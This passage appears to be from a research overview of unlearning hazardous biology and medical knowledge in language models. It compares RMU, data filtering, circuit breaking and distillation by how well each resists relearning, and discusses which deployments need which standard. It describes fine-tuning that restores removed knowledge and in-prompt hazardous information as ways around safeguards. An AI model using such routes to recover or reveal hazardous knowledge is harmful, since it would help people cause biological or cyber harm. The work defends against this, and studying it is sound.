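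The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, with no visible loss of other abilities. That was more than ten times what the alternatives withstood, but RMU was not among them. The method closest to RMU was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, at six layers spread through the model.

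*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested RMU on much smaller models (113 million to 1.03 billion parameters), with medicine as the knowledge to remove. Glarou and Jaggi first filtered the training data, discarding the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens. They then applied RMU to the model trained on the filtered data. They also tried their own method, which takes a gradient ascent step on medical documents at regular intervals throughout pretraining. To measure resistance to relearning, they counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

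The table gives the results for the largest model. The middle columns show how much higher the loss on the correct answers was than in the unfiltered model, so a larger number means more forgetting for medicine and more damage for biology.

| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 |
| Filtering single tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 |
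| Filtering documents, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 |

RMU produced the most forgetting on medical questions but almost no resistance to relearning. The RMU model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to relearn as the filtered model, while the model with suppression during pretraining needed about 20 times as many. In the smaller models, RMU also required only 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as filtering. How much a model forgets before relearning is therefore a poor guide to how long the forgetting lasts, which is a good reason not to choose a layer or a strength by WMDP accuracy alone if the weights will be public.

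Since Glarou and Jaggi didn't apply RMU to an unfiltered model, their figures don't show whether RMU could replace filtering. Their filtered model also stopped resisting further training surprisingly early, after 100,000 tokens, whereas the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted 300 million. Differences between the tests could explain much of this gap, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs facts to answer questions about pathogens.

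The 6.9-billion-parameter models are public, so researchers can use them to run a control that RepSelect's tests lack. They can unlearn biology from the unfiltered model and then check whether it relearns the subject faster than the filtered model learns it.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering requires someone to decide before training which knowledge to keep out of the model. For models that already exist, Lee and colleagues propose unlearning first, by RMU or another method, and then training a new model with random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs on unlabelled text. This is distillation, which developers already use to make smaller and cheaper models. The new model learns only from those outputs. Unused knowledge in the old model's later layers, like that of the neuron in layer 12, doesn't affect the outputs, so it doesn't carry over.

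In the experiments on Korean and on arithmetic, distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they came from, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tried. RMU benefited least in arithmetic, perhaps because it had already done worst there. It kept only 62% accuracy on the skills to retain and left 6.8% on those to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that makes the outputs as uncertain as possible.

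Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They mix the unlearned weights with random noise N:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β sets the scale of the noise (neither is related to RMU's settings). Distillation then restores the lost abilities. A higher α made the model more resistant to relearning but required more repair. At the strongest settings, the result matched that of training on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

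Lee and colleagues tried a mild version of their method on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, setting α to 0.25 and β to zero, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. In tests with four seeds, it slowed relearning after RMU in both biology and cybersecurity. However, MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. They suspect that the repair training was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

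Distillation has a better explanation than RepSelect for why it should work, and comparisons with filtered models support it, though only on small models and artificial tasks. RepSelect has results on larger models and real knowledge, but there is no filtered model to compare it with. One RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes on a single GPU. Neither paper compares the two methods directly.

### Which uses need which standard

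If users can only send prompts and read replies, the model need only meet the weaker standard of not revealing the knowledge, however they ask. Knowledge left in the weights does no harm if it stays hidden. The relevant tests are reworded questions, open-ended questions and attempts to get around the safeguards. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this case, and run-time methods suit it too.

A service that lets customers fine-tune the model is a harder case, because fine-tuning can restore what unlearning removed. Li and colleagues propose that the provider apply unlearning after the customer's training, just before the model goes into use. This works if the provider does it every time and checks the result. Otherwise, the model has to meet the stronger standard of relearning the knowledge no faster than a model without it would learn it.

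Models with published weights always need to meet the stronger standard, that the knowledge is gone and not only hidden. Anyone can download and retrain them without oversight, and the developer can't recall the copies if a weakness turns up later. Much the same applies to a company that fears its weights will be stolen. On present evidence, RMU alone doesn't meet this standard. The best-supported choice is filtering the training data for a new model, and distillation after unlearning or a method like RepSelect for an existing one. Either choice should include a relearning test before release, with a model trained on filtered data as the comparison.

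When the aim is to remove someone's personal details from a service that returns only text, comparing the model's outputs with an oracle's measures most of what the person would care about. Relearning is less of a threat than with hazardous knowledge, because anyone who retrains the model on those details must already have them. Relearning still matters for models with public weights if training on some of a person's details brings back the others.

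A model that can search the web needs further protection even if its weights contain no dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so they recommend combining it with filtering, but no combination they tested withstood every attack.
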